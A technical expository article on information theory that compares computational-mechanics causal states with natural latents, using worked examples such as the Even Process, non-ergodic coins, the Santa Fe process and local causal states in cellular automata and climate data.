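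Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every sequence, and neither keeps any unnecessary information, but they can't translate their states exactly in either direction. The one fact they can translate is whether a closing 1 comes next. The past and the future each determine this fact, so it is a redund, and every mediator must determine it too. It contains 0.971 of the 1.246 bits that past and future share. It is not a natural latent because it leaves out the other 0.275 bits.

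If a process's forward and backward complexities differ, it has no natural latent, because a natural latent would make the forward and backward causal states the same variable under different names. Ellison, Mahoney and colleagues (2011), in *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes*, surveyed processes exhaustively and found that most are irreversible, meaning their statistics change when time runs backwards. Irreversibility alone doesn't prevent translation between the two states, as the repeating pattern 1, 2, 3 showed, but they also found that the memory needed in the two directions generally differs.

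Onggadinata and colleagues point out that a reverse causal state can also serve as a generator's state. Forecasting the time-reversed Random Insertion Process takes 1.846 bits, but Alice's original machine, run in reverse, generates it with 1.522 bits.

### Which agents can translate their states

The examples give the following results when Alice wants to recover her state from Bob's.

| Process | Alice's state | Bob's state | Bits left unknown about Alice's state |
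|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Causal state | Any mediator with no oracular information | 0 |
| Even Process | Causal state | Any mediator | 0 |
| Wet/dry log | Causal state | The minimal generator with states A and B | 0.261 |
| Random Insertion Process | Causal state | Reverse causal state | 0.275 |
| Random Insertion Process | Reverse causal state | Causal state | 0.600 |

Arguably, the failures in the table don't matter in practice, because real predictors see only the past. *Synchronization and Control* defends causal states on similar grounds. Without an oracle, someone using a small non-unifilar model doesn't know its hidden state and must predict from a probability distribution over the hidden states. These distributions, updated as new symbols arrive, correspond one to one with the causal states. Storing the current distribution therefore takes C_μ bits, however small the model is.

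The translation theorem changes if Bob may use only mediators with no oracular information. The causal state S is one of these, so Alice can be sure of recovering her latent from his only if hers is a function of S. Since S is a function of the past, her latent is too. If her latent is also a mediator, it is prescient and determines S, so it must be the causal state. The causal state meets the requirement because every mediator Bob may use determines it. Alice's latent no longer has to be recoverable from the future. For example, any two optimal forecasters of the wet/dry log can recover today's weather from each other's states, although the log has no natural latent.

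This restriction fits machines that store a state to forecast, but generating a future is a different task. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, study how much memory each task takes when the source is a known hidden Markov model in which any hidden state can follow any other. The barometer is one such source. Predicting it exactly takes infinitely many causal states, but a machine that rounds its probabilities can answer any question about the future, however far ahead, to accuracy ε with memory proportional to log(1/ε).

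Generating T symbols takes more memory if the machine updates its state only from the symbols it emits, because small errors accumulate. For sources with two hidden states, Feng and Meng show that the memory needed then grows like log(T/ε). The memory needed no longer depends on T if the machine draws a hidden state at random from its current probabilities and runs the hidden dynamics from there. So a machine that has seen only the past can benefit from a state that the past doesn't determine.

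That state is informative about the future the machine generates, but not about the real one. Löhr makes this distinction when interpreting generative models as predictors, where the simulated future is independent of the real future given the past. In the wet/dry log, suppose a machine draws state B. The real chance of rain tomorrow is still 90% if today was wet and 10% if today was dry. The drawn state therefore doesn't mediate between the real past and the real future, so it isn't a rival to the causal state and the translation theorem doesn't apply to it.

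The objection is weaker when we ask about the concepts in Bob's model instead of the memory he uses to make forecasts. Wentworth and Lorell allow each observer's model to contain latents that the observations don't determine. Bob may explain the barometer readings by whether a front is approaching, even though he never knows for certain. His probability that a front is approaching is a function of the past, and Alice can recover her causal state from it. She can't recover it from whether a front is actually approaching, because that has only two possible values and there are infinitely many causal states.

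## Recovery from many separated stretches of a process

The past and the future meet at the present, so whatever is happening then can leave traces in both. In the Even Process, for example, when a run of 1s crosses the present, either side is enough to tell whether the present splits a pair. Redundancy over past and future is therefore a fairly weak requirement. A stronger one is that a variable be recoverable from each of many separated stretches. The altitude of a weather station meets it, since the altitude can be inferred from any week of the log, however far that week is from the others.

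The stronger requirement involves several stretches B₁, B₂, …, B_n of a series, each a block of consecutive symbols, with gaps between them. The causal state is still a function of the whole past, but a redund Λ must now satisfy H(Λ|B_i) ≤ ε for every stretch B_i.

### A limit on what separated stretches reveal

The dependence between any two stretches limits how much information a redund can contain. The limit follows from Wentworth and Lorell's theorem that a mediator determines every redund to within ε_med + 2ε_red bits. Let the mediator be a constant. It explains none of the dependence between B₁ and B₂, so its mediation error is I(B₁;B₂). Knowing a constant doesn't reduce anyone's uncertainty about Λ, which therefore remains H(Λ). The theorem then gives

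H(Λ) ≤ I(B₁;B₂) + 2ε

The same argument works for every pair of stretches, so the least dependent pair sets the limit.

The 2ε can't disappear entirely. Any latent with at most ε bits of entropy passes the redundancy test automatically, because conditioning on a stretch can't increase its entropy. An approximate redund is therefore interesting only if its entropy is well above ε.

### Mixing processes keep only trivial latents

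In a mixing process, stretches approach independence as the gap between them grows. If the alphabet is finite and the lengths of the stretches stay fixed, each pair of blocks has only finitely many possible values, and the probability of each pair of values approaches the product of the two values' separate probabilities. I(B₁;B₂) therefore goes to zero. By the bound, so does the entropy of any exact redund, but C_μ doesn't depend on the gap.

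The condition on length matters because the bound can be useless for infinite stretches. Dębowski (2011), in *Mixing, Ergodic, and Nonergodic Processes with Rapidly Growing Information between Blocks*, describes a two-symbol process of Bradley's that is mixing even though its infinite past and infinite future share infinite information across every gap. This process still has no exact redunds. A redund could be computed from the past alone or from the distant future alone, so the two computations would have a correlation of 1, but in this process the correlation between any function of the past and any function of the distant future tends to zero. The condition that mutual information between the infinite halves also vanishes is called information regularity, and *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions. A Survey and Some Open Questions* places it among the stronger in a hierarchy of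 mixing conditions.

*Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016) proves that in a finite Markov chain, the mutual information between two moments falls exponentially with the time between them if every state can reach every other and the chain has no fixed cycle. The rate depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. In the wet/dry log this eigenvalue is 0.8, so each extra day multiplies the mutual information by about 0.8² = 0.64.

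The natural-latents literature has a related result, the Telephone Theorem, about information that passes along a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …. *Uncharitable Summary*, a reader's comment on the theorem, calls the mathematics "pretty tautological", since information about M₀ can't be lost forever and the uncertainty must settle at some level. That is easy to prove, but finding the level is harder. In a mixing chain with finitely many states, the uncertainty settles at the full entropy of M₀, so no information about M₀ remains, whereas a strictly alternating chain preserves all of it and the uncertainty is zero.

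### The Even Process with a gap

The Even Process has zero crypticity, so its causal state is an exact natural latent of past and future. We can measure how much this depends on the past and future being adjacent.

Suppose the past ends in causal state S₀ and an observer misses the next k symbols but sees everything after them. The later symbols determine S_k, because crypticity is zero, and they depend on the past only through S_k. The past and the later future therefore share exactly I(S₀;S_k) bits. From state A the process stays in A or moves to B with equal probability, and from B it always returns to A. These transitions give the following values of I(S₀;S_k).

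| Symbols missed | Information the two sides share (bits) | C_μ (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.918 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.918 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.918 |
| 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.918 |

If even one symbol is missing, the exact natural latent no longer exists. The pair (S₀, S₁) can be AA, AB or BA, each with probability 1/3. These combinations connect all the values into one cluster, so the largest redund is a constant. If the symbols after the gap begin with an odd number of 1s, the missing symbol must have been the first half of a pair of 1s, so the earlier state was A. If they begin with an even number, the missing symbol may have been a 0 or the second half of a pair, so the earlier state could have been A or B.

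When ten symbols are missing between the two sides, any exact redund of them contains less than a millionth of a bit. The forecaster still needs 0.918 bits at every moment, but each value of the state is relevant only briefly.

### Information that persists across any gap

Ball, Diakonova and MacKay (2010), in *Quantifying Emergence in terms of Persistent Mutual Information*, measure the information that the past shares with the future after a gap of length τ. With no gap, this is the excess entropy E. Its limit as τ grows is the permanently persistent mutual information, and by the bound above, no exact redund of the past and the remote future can contain more information than this. When a system settles permanently into one of several behaviours that never mix, they find that the limit is the entropy of which behaviour it settles into. Their physical example is magnetisation, in which a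 cooling magnet settles on a direction and keeps it.

They tested the measure on the logistic map, a simple equation that produces anything from regular cycles to chaos as one parameter changes. With a gap of 100,000 steps, the measured information rose by one bit each time the period doubled, and fell to zero when the orbit was fully chaotic. Between these two regimes, the orbit can visit a set of bands in a fixed order while moving chaotically inside each band. There the measure largely reflected the number of bands and not the chaos within them, whereas E also includes short-lived correlations.

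Periodic processes are an exception to the rule that ergodic processes retain no information across long gaps. In the repeating pattern 1, 1, 0, any three symbols in a row reveal the phase, so the 1.58-bit causal state is an exact natural latent over stretches any distance apart. The observer must know when each stretch was taken, because the same three symbols seen at different times can imply different phases at time zero.

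Gmeiner (2012), in *Properties of Persistent Mutual Information and Emergence*, proves for processes with finitely many causal states that

persistent mutual information ≤ E ≤ C_μ

and that the first and last are equal exactly when the remote future determines the causal state. Two of Gmeiner's other propositions are too broad. One gives every Markov process of finite order a persistent mutual information of zero, but strict alternation is a Markov process and keeps 1 bit for ever. The other makes persistent mutual information equal to E only when the entropy rate is zero, yet for independent tosses of a fair coin both are zero and the entropy rate is 1 bit.

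### A coin whose bias never changes

In a non-ergodic process, the causal state includes information that never changes. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one with a 30% chance of heads and the other with a 70% chance, and then tosses it forever. In an infinite past, the frequency of heads is 0.3 or 0.7 with probability 1. All pasts with the same frequency give the same forecast, so there are two causal states, one for each coin, and C_μ = 1 bit.

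We can identify the coin as surely from the future as from the past, so χ = 0 and the label "30%" or "70%" is the natural latent of past and future. Unlike the state of the Even Process, the label is still a natural latent when there are gaps between the stretches. The tosses are independent given the coin, so the label mediates exactly between any stretches, and we can identify it from any long stretch. Guessing the coin from the majority of 100 tosses is wrong fewer than two times in 100,000.

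Short stretches reveal much less. Two single tosses share only 0.019 bits. Longer stretches share more, up to a limit of 1 bit, and widening the gap between them does not reduce the information they share.

Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, divide the information that past and future share into an ergodic and a non-ergodic part. If Θ labels the component that the process has entered, then

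I(past; future) = I(past; future | Θ) + I(past; future; Θ)

The first term is the dependence that remains within a component. The second is

H(Θ) + H(Θ | past, future) − H(Θ | past) − H(Θ | future)

and it reduces to H(Θ) when the past and the future each determine the label. For the two coins, the first term is zero and the second is 1 bit.

If the bias can be any number between 0 and 1, the second term grows without limit. Crutchfield and Marzen show that two stretches of lengths M and N share about (K/2) log₂(MN/(M + N)) bits, plus a constant, when the component has K continuous parameters. A coin has one parameter, so doubling both stretches adds half a bit. Two batches of 1,000 flips share about 3.9 bits, and two batches of 2,000 share about 4.4. With an infinite past, the causal state is the exact bias, which has infinite entropy and can't be determined exactly from any finite stretch.

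Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, gives a theorem on which processes have permanent labels of this kind. A stationary process is non-ergodic if and only if there is a binary fact Z, not certain in advance, that one fixed rule can read from any stretch of the process with a probability of error that tends to zero as the stretch gets longer.

Every non-ergodic process has such a fact because some string of symbols has a long-run frequency that differs from one run of the process to another. We can define Z as whether that frequency is above a threshold chosen between its possible values. Counting the string in a long stretch then reveals Z, wherever the stretch begins. Dębowski gives the example of a book taken at random from a library, where the frequencies of words such as "bijection" and "fossil" soon show whether the subject is mathematics or palaeontology.

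The converse is easiest to see when the rule recovers the fact Z exactly from windows of a fixed length. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, prove that applying a fixed rule to a sliding window of an ergodic process produces another ergodic process. If the rule always returns Z, its output repeats the same value forever. An ergodic process can repeat one value forever only if that value was certain from the start, so Z is trivial.

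This argument doesn't apply to the phase of 1, 1, 0, because the rule for recovering the phase at time zero changes with the date of the stretch. Someone with an undated fragment of a series can recover the coin's bias but not the phase at time zero.

### A label and a phase

A causal state can contain both permanent and temporary information. For example, a fair coin toss at the start could choose between the Golden Mean Process, which never emits two 0s in a row, and the same process with 0 and 1 swapped, which never emits two 1s in a row. The chosen process then runs forever.

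An infinite past contains 11 or 00, but never both, so it reveals which process is running. It also reveals the phase, meaning which of the two states that process is in. Pasts from the two processes always give different forecasts, because one kind of future contains 00 and the other contains 11. There are therefore four causal states, with probabilities 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6, and

C_μ = 1 bit of label + 0.918 bits of phase = 1.918 bits

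The excess entropy likewise divides into 1 bit for the label and the 0.252 bits that past and future share within either process. The crypticity is still 0.667 bits, so past and future have no exact natural latent even without a gap.

| | Label (bits) | Phase (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for forecasting, C_μ | 1 | 0.918 | 1.918 |
| Shared by past and future, E | 1 | 0.252 | 1.252 |
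| Shared across a gap of ten symbols | 1 | less than 0.000001 | 1.000 |

A short stretch is usually enough to reveal the label. A block of 20 symbols reveals it unless the block alternates strictly between 0 and 1, which happens with probability 1/768. The two processes produce such a block equally often, so it leaves one bit of uncertainty about the label. The average uncertainty after 20 symbols is therefore 1/768 of a bit, or about 0.0013 bits.

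Once the gap is at least ten symbols long, the label is also very nearly a mediator, because the stretches share less than a millionth of a bit given the label. It is therefore an approximate natural latent. To show that nothing else is recoverable, let Λ be any redund over the stretches with error ε. Since a mediator determines every redund,

H(Λ | label) ≤ I(B₁;B₂ | label) + 2ε

With small errors, Λ is almost a function of the label, which excludes the phase.

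The label by itself is a poor summary for forecasting. Knowing only which process is running leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol, compared with 0.667 bits when the causal state is known. An optimal forecaster therefore has to keep the phase, even though it can't be confirmed from any distant stretch.

The same division applies to any mixture of mixing processes. The label is a function of the causal state, and C_μ is the entropy of the label plus the average statistical complexity of the components. As the gaps between stretches grow, only the label remains recoverable. If a component is periodic, its phase also remains recoverable.

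### Slow change

Many things that people treat as permanent eventually change. Consider a symbol that takes two values and switches with probability 0.001 at each step. The process is mixing, so information about the symbol's current value is lost in the long run. But someone who knows the current value is only 0.08 bits uncertain about the value 10 steps away. At 1,000 steps, the uncertainty is 0.99 bits out of a possible 1.

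Ball and colleagues describe slow variables as choices that a system nearly conserves. Wentworth and Lorell expect that such a variable can be an approximate natural latent. To check this, we can add one to the wet/dry log by having each day's entry also name which of two observers is on duty. The observers swap with probability 0.001 each day, whatever the weather. The causal state then has 2 bits, one for the weather and one for the observer.

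Suppose the two parts are the entries for two separate days, and the latent is the name of the observer on the first day. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about this name given the second entry. The mediation error is the information that the weather on the two days still shares given the name.

| Days apart | Redundancy error (bits) | Mediation error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.531 |
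| 10 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| 30 | 0.190 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.439 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.987 | almost 0 |

When two entries are from neighbouring days, the observer's name is easy to recover but doesn't explain the weather they share. When they are 1,000 days apart, their weather is no longer dependent, but the name is almost impossible to recover. The total error is smallest, at about 0.09 bits, when the entries are about nine days apart. An approximate natural latent therefore exists only for a range of gaps. Adding a third entry from three years later would rule one out, because the redundancy condition applies to every part.

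Slow variables like this seem to be rare in systems chosen at random. *Patterns that persist* (2021) finds that, in randomly generated Markov systems, the average information about the past decays exponentially, as does the fraction of systems that retain a bit or more. Only a few 12-state systems kept at least 0.7 bits at long lags. These results may be a poor guide to how common slow variables are in the world we observe, because structures that break down quickly are less likely to last long enough to be observed. The paper compares this filter to natural selection and calls it "persistence of the most persistent".

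### Texts that keep restating the same facts

Dębowski's Santa Fe process has infinitely many permanent choices, rather than the single permanent label of the earlier examples. It is a simple model of a text that describes an unchanging world, and it is named after the Santa Fe Institute, where Dębowski discovered it.

Before the text begins, a fair coin toss settles each of infinitely many facts Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, …, as 0 or 1. Each statement in the text then picks a number K at random and gives the value of that fact:

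X_i = (K_i, Z_{K_i})

Small numbers come up more often than large ones, with P(K = k) proportional to 1/k^α for some α greater than 1. A fact has the same value every time it appears in the text.

Given all the facts, the statements are independent of one another. An infinite stretch includes every fact, so the past and the future each determine the whole list. The list is therefore both the causal state and the natural latent, as with the two coins, but its entropy is infinite.

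Finite stretches reveal only some of the facts. After n statements, fact k is still unknown with probability (1 − P(k))ⁿ, which is also its remaining uncertainty in bits. With α = 2, the tenth fact has 0.54 bits of uncertainty left after 100 statements and 0.002 bits after 1,000. The hundredth fact's uncertainty takes about 100,000 statements to fall to 0.002 bits.

Two stretches share a bit for each fact that both of them mention. The probability that both mention fact k is the square of the probability that one does, so Dębowski's 2011 paper on mixing obtains

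I(B₁;B₂) = Σ_k (1 − (1 − P(k))ⁿ)²

for two stretches of n statements each. The derivation is for adjacent stretches, but the gap makes no difference because the facts never change. The sum grows in proportion to n^(1/α). For α = 2 it is about 8 bits for stretches of 100 statements and about 80 bits for stretches of 10,000.

This growth prevents any short list of facts from being a good natural latent over finite stretches. Take two stretches of 10,000 statements, again with α = 2, and let the latent be the first 30 facts. Either stretch alone leaves a total of about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about these facts, so redundancy is nearly perfect. But the stretches share another 50 bits about rarer facts, which the latent leaves out. Adding those facts reduces the mediation error but makes the latent harder to recover, because many rare facts appear in only one stretch.

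No generator with a finite number of hidden states could produce such a text, because k hidden states limit the information between adjacent blocks to log₂ k bits, however long the blocks are (Dębowski, 2011, *Excess entropy in natural language*). The article also discusses a conjecture by the engineer Wolfgang Hilberg, which implies that this information grows as a power law in human language too. The original evidence for the conjecture was thin, with about a dozen data points from an experiment in which Shannon had people guess the next letter from contexts of up to about 100 characters. Dębowski leaves the task of identifying the independent facts in real texts to future research.

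Shared information can grow as a power law even when the facts aren't permanent. Dębowski also constructs a version in which each fact occasionally flips, to represent changing subjects such as culture or geography. If fact k's probability of flipping is positive but no greater than its chance of being mentioned, the information shared by adjacent blocks still grows as n^(1/α). But this process is mixing, so the information shared by two stretches of fixed length goes to zero as they move apart, and no fact remains recoverable from both. E can therefore be infinite even when no lasting latent exists.

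*There Are Fewer Facts Than Words* (2022) uses a third version, in which the facts are a fixed sequence of bits and only the choice of what to mention is random. This process is ergodic. Its texts can look exactly like those of the original, and a reader can extract the same facts from them. But each fact has zero entropy, because anyone who knows the process's probabilities knows the facts. The causal state and the natural latent are both constants.

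Whether a lasting fact counts as a latent depends on the probabilities an observer starts with. Wentworth and Lorell's Alice and Bob can treat the facts as a natural latent only if both are uncertain about them beforehand. An observer who calculates probabilities with a computer program couldn't know every fact in advance if the number of recoverable facts keeps growing as a power of the text's length. Such growth requires the fixed sequence to be algorithmically random, and Dębowski notes that processes of this kind have uncomputable distributions.

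## Causal-state constructions for many variables and for space

A causal state is defined for a single cut between past and future, whereas a natural latent can have any number of parts. The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who remarked in informal notes that natural latents generalise causal states, proposed a construction that would connect the two. It treats each variable in turn as the one to predict from all the others.

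Let x and x′ be two joint outcomes of the variables X₁, …, X_n. They are equivalent when

P(X_i | the other values in x) = P(X_i | the other values in x′) for every i

Let Λ be the class that contains the actual outcome. Gietelink Oldenziel claimed that this leave-one-out construction gives a natural latent, but gave no proof and was unsure whether the redundancy would be strong or only weak.

### Two variables give two causal states

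When the two variables are the past and future of a process, the construction returns the causal state S paired with the reverse causal state S⁻, because it requires predictions to match in both directions of time. Crutchfield and colleagues had already introduced this pair as the bidirectional causal state. Its entropy, E + χ + χ⁻, is the memory needed to predict and retrodict from the same moment.

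The pair (S, S⁻) mediates between the past and the future because the past, S, S⁻ and the future form a Markov chain in that order. Redundancy is harder to satisfy because the past determines S but leaves χ⁻ bits of uncertainty about S⁻, and the future determines S⁻ but leaves χ bits of uncertainty about S.

| Process | Entropy of the pair (bits) | Bits the past fails to reveal | Bits the future fails to reveal |
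|---|---|---|---|
| Even Process | 0.918 | 0 | 0 |
| Wet/dry log | 1.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Golden Mean Process | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Random Insertion Process | 2.122 | 0.600 | 0.275 |

For the Random Insertion Process, the pair's two redundancy errors add up to 0.88 bits. The forward causal state alone has a total error of 0.275 bits, because the past determines it. So when crypticity is positive, the construction approximates a natural latent less well than the causal state does.

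### Three bits with an even sum

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and choose X₃ so that the sum of the three bits is even. The possible outcomes are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. Any two bits determine the third, so the leave-one-out predictions for an outcome are its three bits. The predictions differ for every outcome, so the construction returns the whole outcome, which has 2 bits of entropy.

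The whole outcome is a mediator, as is any complete set of observations. We can recover it from any two bits, so it satisfies weak redundancy exactly. But a single bit leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it, so it fails strong redundancy.

No latent is both a strong redund and a mediator here. A strong redund must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent, it must be constant. A constant isn't a mediator, because the three bits have a total correlation of 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

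Allowing small errors doesn't help. Suppose that each bit leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about some latent Λ. X₁ and X₂ share no information, so the bound for separated stretches gives H(Λ) ≤ 2ε. The mediation error of Λ is

1 − I(X₁;Λ) − I(X₂;Λ) − I(X₃;Λ) + I(X₁,X₂,X₃;Λ)

Because X₁ and X₂ are independent, the last term is at least I(X₁;Λ) + I(X₂;Λ). The mediation error is therefore at least 1 − I(X₃;Λ), which is at least 1 − 2ε. So a latent that is easy to recover from each bit leaves nearly all of the dependence unexplained.

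Every mediator must determine the whole outcome, because the bits are independent given its value, yet any two fix the third, which is possible only if all three are certain. Wyner's common information is therefore 2 bits for the three variables, although it is zero for any two. Liu, Xu and Chen (2010), in *The Common Information of N Dependent Random Variables*, prove that this quantity never falls when variables are added, while Gács and Körner's never rises. They remark that "common information" may not be a suitable name for Wyner's quantity with more than two variables.

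The whole outcome is a complete copy of the data, so weak redundancy and mediation together don't guarantee that a latent summarises anything.

### Mediation can fail with three variables

The construction always gives a mediator for two variables, but it can fail to do so for three or more, as the following example shows.

Suppose the majority value of three bits is 1 with probability 3/4, and the four outcomes with a given majority are equally likely. If we know two of the bits and they are equal, they determine the majority, and the third is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If they differ, the third bit determines the majority, so it is 1 with probability 3/4.

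The prediction for each bit therefore depends only on whether the other two match. The outcomes 000 and 111 give the same predictions, and so do 001 and 110. Λ records which bits match but not their values. Once we know which bits match, any one bit determines the other two. Conditioning on Λ raises the total correlation of the three bits from 0.05 bits to 1.62 bits.

The construction is still useful because it finds an exact natural latent whenever one exists. Let N be a natural latent over the variables, with either weak or strong redundancy.

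1. The variables other than X_i determine N. By mediation, they add nothing about X_i once N is known. The prediction of X_i from the others is therefore P(X_i | N).
2. All the leave-one-out predictions are then functions of N, so N determines Λ.
3. By mediation, the distribution of the whole outcome given N is the product of these predictions. Two values of N with the same Λ would therefore give the same distribution over outcomes. But N is a function of the outcome, so different values of N can't share any outcomes. Λ therefore determines N.

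We can test whether a natural latent exists by computing Λ and checking it for mediation and redundancy. If Λ fails either condition, no other latent satisfies both. For two variables, this amounts to checking whether χ = 0. Every process has causal states, but a natural latent exists only when the leave-one-out classes satisfy both conditions.

Gietelink Oldenziel recognised that these constructions often fail the redundancy condition. For an arbitrary distribution over many bits, each outcome usually gives different predictions, so the construction returns the complete data. When one bit is hidden, the complete data can be recovered only if the other bits determine that bit.

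Another of Gietelink Oldenziel's examples puts each of several independent messages into two buckets. The latent has to contain all the messages, but merging the two buckets that hold each message leaves independent buckets. A later correction credits Sam Eisenstat with pointing out that this construction fails the redundancy condition. It does fail if each bucket must reveal every message, or if the buckets have been merged. But if we keep the buckets separate and leave out only one, its message is still in the other bucket, so weak redundancy holds.

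*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a closely related method that redraws all the variables at once, each from its distribution given the original values of the others. These distributions are the leave-one-out predictions, so the redrawn variables are a noisy reading of Λ. The article calls them a "competitively optimal" approximate natural latent.

### Local causal states

A field, such as the daily weather at each of a long row of stations, has a value at every place and time. *Optimal Nonlinear Prediction of Random Fields on Networks* (Shalizi, 2003) constructs a separate causal state for each place and time. We could also treat each day's readings from the entire row as one symbol and find the causal states of the resulting series, but with many stations the same readings would almost never occur twice.

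The construction assumes that influences spread at a limited speed. Suppose weather moves at most one station per day. Today's reading at a station can then depend on yesterday's readings at three stations, those of the day before at five, and so on. These readings and today's own make up the past light cone of that point. The future light cone contains all later readings that the point could influence. Shalizi borrows the term from relativity but stresses that it is only an analogy.

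Two past light cones l and l′ are equivalent when

P(future light cone | l) = P(future light cone | l′)

The local causal state at a point is the class that contains the point's past light cone. Shalizi proves that, like an ordinary causal state, it is sufficient, minimal and unique, and that it mediates between the point's past and future light cones.

Shalizi proves that the local states of all the points at one time are enough to predict the future of the entire network optimally, so compressing each cone separately loses no information about how different places will behave together. We can update a local state, or find the state at a neighbouring point, using only the current state and the readings that enter the new past light cone.

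The local states also have a Markov property over time. Given the states one step earlier at the same place and its neighbours, the state at a point is independent of all the other states in its past light cone.

Shalizi conjectures something stronger, that the local states form a Markov field in space and time. Each state would then be independent of all the more distant ones given the states around it. By a standard theorem, we could then describe the whole field by local interactions between states, as physicists describe a magnet. Shalizi argues that any common cause of two states far apart must lie further back than the preceding step, so the states at that step should already account for its effects. He calls this argument "not really rigorous", and it considers only points at the same time or earlier, while a Markov field must also include later points. The conjecture has some support,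 because the states did form Markov fields in every system on a regular lattice that had been checked by 2003.

Even a proof would establish only mediation, meaning that a ring of states separates the inside from the outside. It would not show that either side reveals the other's state.

### Whether a distant patch reveals the local state

The past light cone determines the local state by definition. The coincidence theorem used only the sufficiency and minimality of causal states, so it also applies here. If the local state has finite entropy, the two light cones have an exact natural latent if and only if the future light cone determines the local state. Whether a patch of the field far from both cones determines the local state depends on the pattern.

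Cellular automata provide exact examples. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and a fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. *Local Causal States and Discrete Coherent Structures* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2018) studies the regular backgrounds, called domains, that such rules produce. In the domain of rule 54, the row alternates between repeated 0001 and repeated 1110, with a shift that gives the full pattern a period of four steps. This domain has eight local causal states, four for each kind of row.

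If all phases of this pattern are equally likely, the local state has 3 bits of entropy. Any three neighbouring cells determine it, however far away they are. The four positions in 0001 give the triples 000, 001, 010 and 100, and those in 1110 give the other four, so each triple identifies one phase, provided the observer knows where and when the cells were read. Since the phase fixes the whole pattern, the local state is an exact natural latent over distant patches, like the phase of 1, 1, 0.

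Rupe and Crutchfield find that the eight local causal states in the domain of rule 22 repeat every four cells and every four steps, although the domain looks random. The state at one point therefore determines the state everywhere in the domain. Here too, a distant patch can determine the local state at a point, but not the values of individual cells, if it covers enough cells and steps to determine its own state.

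The answer changes if the row starts from independent coin flips. After t steps, a cell can depend only on starting cells at most t places away. Two patches more than 2t cells apart therefore share no starting cells, so they are exactly independent, and neither provides any information about the other's local states. The row may have formed stretches of domain by then, but structures between them can shift the phase. A patch reliably indicates the local state only within its own unbroken stretch of domain.

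### Finding storms and vortices

In the later work, Rupe and Crutchfield try to find these breaks in the pattern. They define a coherent structure as a localised region that breaks the symmetry of the surrounding domain and persists from one step to the next. The method needs only the recorded field, not the rule that produced it. For the automata they tested, its results agreed closely with those of an older method that does use the rule.

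Applying local causal states to the weather took more computing power. *DisCo* (2019) presented the first implementation that spread their reconstruction over many processors, but detecting extreme weather was still a goal. *Unsupervised Discovery of Extreme Weather Events Using Universal Representations of Emergent Organization* (Rupe, Kashinath and colleagues, 2023) then applied local causal states to climate data. Weather fields are continuous, so the states have to be approximated by clustering similar light cones.

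The review *On Principles of Emergent Organization* (Rupe and Crutchfield, 2023) reports that a subset of the states found from the flow of water vapour identifies hurricanes, in agreement with climate scientists' specialised criteria. The states also identify atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) and individual vortices in simulated two-dimensional turbulence. The number of vortices identified falls over time at the expected power-law rate.

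These results show that local prediction can recover structures that people already recognise, without labelled examples. The method can find a hurricane even if the hurricane can't be recovered from a distant patch of sky. Observations of one storm at different hours might each reveal lasting facts about it, such as its size, and those facts could be natural latents over the observations. But the local causal state at a point inside the storm must also retain any passing detail that affects what happens next.

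## Approximate redundancy, finite data and lossy prediction

When the crypticity χ is zero, the causal state is the exact natural latent of past and future; otherwise no exact natural latent exists. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning that a joint distribution picked at random almost never has one. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* adds that correlated Gaussian variables have one only in degenerate cases. Real applications therefore must tolerate small errors, and the causal state can then differ greatly from the best approximate natural latent.

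### When a constant does better than the causal state

For the perturbed coin at r = 0.49, a constant is an excellent approximate natural latent and the causal state is a very poor one. The coin's past and future share only 0.0003 bits, so the constant has a mediation error of 0.0003 bits and no redundancy error. The causal state has no mediation error, but its redundancy error is 0.9997 bits, because the future leaves that much of the state's 1 bit unknown.

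The total error is 1 − H(r) for the constant and H(r) for the causal state. The constant has the smaller error when r is between about 0.11 and 0.89, and the two errors are equal at those endpoints. The wet/dry log, with r = 0.1, is just outside this range. Its causal state has an error of 0.47 bits and a constant has 0.53, and both errors are too large for a good natural latent.

*Alfred Harwood's Shortform* makes the same comparison for any two variables X and Y. The error is H(X|Y) for a copy of X, H(Y|X) for a copy of Y, and I(X;Y) for a constant. The best deterministic latent therefore has an error no larger than the smallest of these. Harwood finds that when the dependence between X and Y is weak enough, no small change to the constant latent reduces its error, even a change that adds noise.

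The same gap can appear when the latent is not a constant and explains nearly all of the dependence between past and future. Suppose a coin toss permanently assigns one of two observers to the station, every entry includes the observer's name, and the weather changes each day with probability 0.49. Past and future now share 1.0003 bits. The name accounts for 1 bit and can be read exactly from either the past or the future, so it is a natural latent to within 0.0003 bits. The causal state has 2 bits because it must also include today's weather.

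### What remains of the coincidence theorem

The proof of the coincidence theorem relies on the refinement lemma, which applies only to summaries that predict exactly as well as the whole past. A summary that predicts almost as well can leave much of the causal state undetermined. In the last example, the name predicts almost perfectly but leaves one bit of the causal state unknown.

We can still bound the difference in size. Let Λ be a latent of past and future with mediation error at most ε_med, such that each side leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about it. The chain rule gives

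E ≤ I(past; future, Λ) = I(past; Λ) + I(past; future | Λ) ≤ H(Λ) + ε_med

The limit on redunds derived for separated stretches also applies to past and future, so H(Λ) ≤ E + 2ε_red. Together these give

E − ε_med ≤ H(Λ) ≤ E + 2ε_red

An approximate natural latent must therefore have an entropy close to E, whereas the causal state has an entropy of C_μ = E + χ. If the errors are small, the causal state's entropy is larger by almost exactly the crypticity, χ.

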